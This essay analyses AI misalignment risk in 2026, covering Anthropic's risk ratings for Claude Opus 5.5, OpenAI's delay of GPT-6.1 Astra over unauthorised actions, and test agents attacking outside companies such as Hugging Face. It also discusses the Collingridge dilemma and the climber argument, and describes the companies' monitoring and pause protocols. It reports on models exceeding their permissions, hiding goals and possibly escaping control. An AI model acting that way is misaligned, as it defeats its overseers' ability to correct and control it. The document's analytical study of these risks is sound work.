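| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| The models have severe misalignment in all contexts that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts and that Anthropic has missed | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or the kind limited to some contexts | Likely |
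| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the kind present in all contexts | Somewhat likely |

The safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to hold if a model were severely misaligned in every context and Anthropic had missed it. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It judges such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of these alone, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

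That is reasonable if the four are fairly independent. But a model that hid its goals well could mislead both the people who tested earlier models and those who test this one. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of the report, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

The August report concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unnamed second model, so the rating for Opus 5.5 also needs evidence that the new model is no worse. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which uses simulated scenarios to try to bring out bad behaviour. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of scenarios at roughly 2,000. They now include impossible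 tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Outside evaluators, including METR, also examined the model before release. Anthropic says the testing "still has limits".

Not all the results improved. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This is mainly a misuse problem, and a model can follow bad instructions without having a bad goal of its own. Anthropic also reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, which limits one route to a loss of control.

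In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had still described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". Anthropic's rating therefore got worse over the same summer in which its audit scores got better. This can happen because the audit measures behaviour in known scenarios, while the rating also covers what Anthropic may have missed and what a more capable model could do. The card's summary gives no number for "low" or "very low", so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

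### GPT-6.1 Astra

Six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press. The model was much better at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. In November, OpenAI still cited the model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards.

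OpenAI needed less evidence for this decision than Anthropic needed for the opposite one. Anthropic had to argue from what its testers did not find, whereas a few confirmed cases of a model exceeding its permissions are enough to refute the claim that it stays within them. Testers don't have to know the model's goals, and it matters little whether the test situations were typical. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, since a model trying to look good would have hidden the behaviour.

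Holding a model back can still be a mistake. If it misbehaved only because it responded to the test as if it were a game, patients or programmers would be waiting for a model that was already safe enough. But OpenAI can end a delay after another month of tests, while it can't undo harm that a released model has caused. OpenAI has not published the failure rate it saw or the rate it would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would have passed the same tests.

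## Whether learning from mistakes can replace foresight

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about how the model behaved, not because anyone had predicted years earlier what it would do. Most technologies became safer in much the same way, with engineers finding the cause after something went wrong and fixing it in the next version. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, regulators introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. If people can make AI safe this way, its designers need far less foresight.

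### The argument from trial and error

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems fail early, while the damage is still small.
2. People notice the failures.
3. People can correct what went wrong.
4. The lessons still apply to stronger systems.

If all four are true, developers don't have to predict a failure. They only have to survive it and find out why it happened.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. They also expect that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone let it make important decisions. They therefore doubt the story of an AI that takes over the world's resources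 to make paperclips, since a system that took orders so literally would have failed many earlier tests. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put such a machine in charge of a factory.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program from the company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is an excellent clue in old records but doesn't help a doctor who has yet to recognise the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor give this kind of risk as a major reason why organisations are slow to use complex models for important decisions.

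AI companies defend gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, on similar grounds. People use each model while it is still weak enough for them to cope with its faults, and the company learns from their experience before it releases the next. A company that kept its models in the laboratory for ten years would face all the unexpected uses at once, with a much stronger system. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then more people working on defence.

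Narayanan and Kapoor admit that trial and error might not always work. Companies in a race might cut corners. A fault in one agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data everywhere at once. People may also be unable to recognise the harm. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a fault in the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. The essay leaves out military AI.

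### How the premises fared in 2026

AI agents' attacks on outside companies during tests in 2026 partly fit the argument. The known damage was limited, and the developers changed their methods afterwards. But they took weeks or months to discover some of the failures. Anthropic's tests before release had missed how severe the problem was, and the company says monitoring gets harder to improve as models advance.

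The incidents also weaken the point about slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face had never adopted them. A hospital can protect its patients from new software by waiting to buy it, but waiting won't protect the hospital from a model that someone else is still testing.

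OpenAI has some evidence that lessons carry over to later models. It took the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of these tests, while the more capable Astra never tried. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, when it already knew which behaviour it wanted to remove. Its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the improvement in one model didn't guarantee that the next would be safe.

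### The single-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can learn from the failures of weak systems. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about the first system powerful enough to defeat everybody who might try to stop it:

1. Until such a system exists, people can test their safety methods only on weaker ones.
2. If people keep building stronger systems, they will one day run such a system for the first time.
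3. If their methods fail then, the system will prevent them from correcting it.
4. The methods therefore have to work on the first attempt.

If this is right, people can't always correct what went wrong, and the lessons may not carry over, since everything they know about the new system will come from systems that could not have won. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Many probes work the first time, but their engineers understand the physics far better than AI developers understand how training shapes a model's goals. Unlike a probe, an AI might also have a reason to behave well until it is released and badly afterwards.

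Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can prevent a capable system from acquiring so much power, for example by limiting what it can access. They treat deception as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining a model's internals and using other AI to detect it. They also reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability. The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI will keep resembling older technologies, because they may be gradual only at first.

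Whether learning from mistakes can replace foresight depends largely on how different the first system that people couldn't stop would be from the last one they could. If the two were nearly alike, experience with the earlier one would usually be a good guide to the later one. A fast intelligence explosion would make the difference larger. Deception is a worse problem for trial and error, because a system that was waiting for its chance might be almost identical to its predecessor and still behave very differently once the chance came.

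### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a failure that leaves everyone alive can be hard to correct. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

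Suppose a hospital starts using an AI assistant to write discharge letters. In the first month, the hospital could return to its old method in an afternoon, but it has seen too few letters to learn that the assistant leaves out an important drug warning in one of every 5,000. Three years later, it has found the fault, but it has also retrained its staff and cancelled the contract for its old software, so replacing the assistant might take a year.

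The hospital can still correct its mistake, though with difficulty, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a mistake that nobody could correct. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and continuing to look for errors after making them. For example, the hospital could keep its old software for a few years and practise working without the assistant one day a month.

Slow adoption gives people more time to learn about a technology before they depend on it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that institutions will have enough time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a parliament had taken those four years to pass a law designed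 for the early models, the law would now apply to far more capable ones.

### The climb to Armageddon

Safety measures might even make things worse by postponing the failures that people could learn from. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip but won't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would fall from higher up. The three philosophers argue about AI in the same way:

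1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't add safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would reject. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

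An optimist could reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage is easy while preventing it takes precision. Even if AI helped with safety, the balance between safety and danger might fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make a disaster certain.

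Other critics would limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces similar difficulties, since undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. They concede that one kind of measure could be worthwhile. It would be like handles fixed to a rock face, which would help a climber get higher but which she could also grab as she fell.

A more serious problem is that AI may fail more than once. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of failing each year, and that a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first year, with the damage per failure growing by 20 per cent a year.

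| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage from the first failure | Expected damage from all failures in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 13 |
| 25%, with a safety measure | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The safety measure doubles the expected damage from the first failure, as the argument implies, but it halves the total. The last column is for the case in which people carry on after every failure and learn nothing from it. Similarly, a fall from four feet protects the climber only if she then gives up or learns to climb better. Otherwise she will start again and be just as high up the next day.

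Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. They agree that people should save the village if the other attacks will happen anyway, but suggest that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That reply assumes people learn from failure. Yet when others defend safety measures by appealing to such learning, Cappelen and colleagues answer that organisations probably can't apply the lessons fast enough. If that answer is right, the case against safety measures is weaker, because it also depends on people learning from early failures.

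The argument still identifies a real danger. Suppose a company installs a filter that deletes a model's worst answers and keeps no record of them. The model seems fine, and the company learns about the fault only when a stronger model gets past the filter. If the company kept a record of what the filter stops, it would learn about the fault before it caused damage.

### Choosing when nobody can foresee the outcome

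Suppose a new model has an 80 per cent chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20 per cent chance of doing harm. The harm amounts to 100 units if nobody can undo it, but only 5 if the company can withdraw the model quickly.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release, with harm that nobody can undo | −12 |
| Release, with quick withdrawal | 7 |
| Spend 3 units on research that reveals the outcome, then release only if it is good | 5 |
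| Never release | 0 |

With these invented figures, trial and error is the best choice if people can undo the harm. If they can't, research is better, but only if it can reveal the outcome. If the harm is permanent and no research can predict it, the company's best choice is not to release the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor want designers to make an AI system's actions reversible and to give it access only to what its task requires. A company can reverse a decision to offer a model through its website, but it can't recall weights it has published. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open release, because they think keeping AI in a few hands creates a single point of failure. They admit that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control.

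Kapoor and Narayanan's general policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit and repair damage. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that policymakers will have to react to unforeseeable impacts instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that the change won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Resilience also requires foresight, though less detailed foresight. A hospital can keep backups without knowing who will attack it, but somebody first has to expect attacks and pay for the backups.

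Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, put more emphasis on keeping options open. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to preserve as many long-term options as it can, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says that people need to retain meaningful control over their future, and that rival powers need enough stability to make this possible. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) goes further, arguing that catastrophic, irreversible risks should rule out some strategies before leaders weigh their own citizens' interests against other people's.

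Options can conflict, since publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it but makes it impossible to withdraw. Time may be the scarcest resource. A note in RAND's *Research and Commentary* says that nuclear strategists had time to adapt but that there won't be time to adapt to highly general AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend not building a superintelligence at all, which makes sense if the harm would be permanent and nobody can learn enough beforehand. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the weaker claim that uncertainty about such systems doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions before it is too late. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting who can have powerful AI. They think that enforcing the restrictions would require ever wider government powers over what people may publish and research, and that a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat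 them. This is a strong objection to restrictions, but it doesn't show that building a superintelligence would be safe.

Slower development is a compromise that gives people longer to notice and correct each model's faults before the next one arrives, though it helps less with faults that appear only in stronger models. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" because it wants alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities.

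### What the pauses covered

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

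During this time, OpenAI separated risky work more strictly from the internet, attacked its own systems to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough programs. If these programs flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers.

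Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a program to flag bad behaviour during training, designed so that models would not learn to evade it. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still on hold pending a manual review or a better version of the program.

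Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, though Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported that this began in early April, before the pause. Gizmodo found no date for resuming the outside tests, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was lifting that pause.

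Both companies stopped some work after a failure, repaired what they could and carried on, so the pauses were part of trial and error. Competitors also could not have counted on these pauses. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

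### Evidence that would favour one view

The premises of the trial-and-error argument make different predictions, so people can check them separately.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures come early and small | Each serious failure follows milder ones of the same kind | A serious failure comes without any milder ones |
| People notice them | Developers' own monitors catch most failures within hours | Later searches keep finding failures that are months old |
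| People can correct them | The behaviour stays away in tests that played no part in the repair | It returns when the circumstances change |
| Lessons carry over | A repair developed on one model works on a much stronger one | Each new model needs new repairs |

A developer could test whether lessons from past mistakes carry over to a stronger model by publishing a forecast before training it. If the developer predicted that a repair would keep unauthorised actions below one run in 1,000, and an outside tester then found them in ten runs per 1,000, the repair would have failed even if nobody was harmed.

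Evidence for the single-attempt argument is harder to get safely. Researchers could give weak models simulated chances to escape, some likely to succeed and some not, and see whether the models try only the likely ones. If they did, good behaviour when escape is unlikely would be weak evidence of how a system strong enough to escape would behave. If they didn't, that would be mildly reassuring, but a stronger model might recognise the simulation.

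Narayanan and Kapoor agree that research could help. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further study might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. The comparison supports foresight more than trial and error, since the astronomers measured the asteroid's path years before it could have hit.

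The climber argument would gain support if developers with the strongest safeguards failed less often but much more severely than others, and caused more harm in total. It would lose support if their safeguards also revealed faults before they harmed anyone. Companies could help settle this by publishing the attempts their safeguards stopped and the failures that got through.
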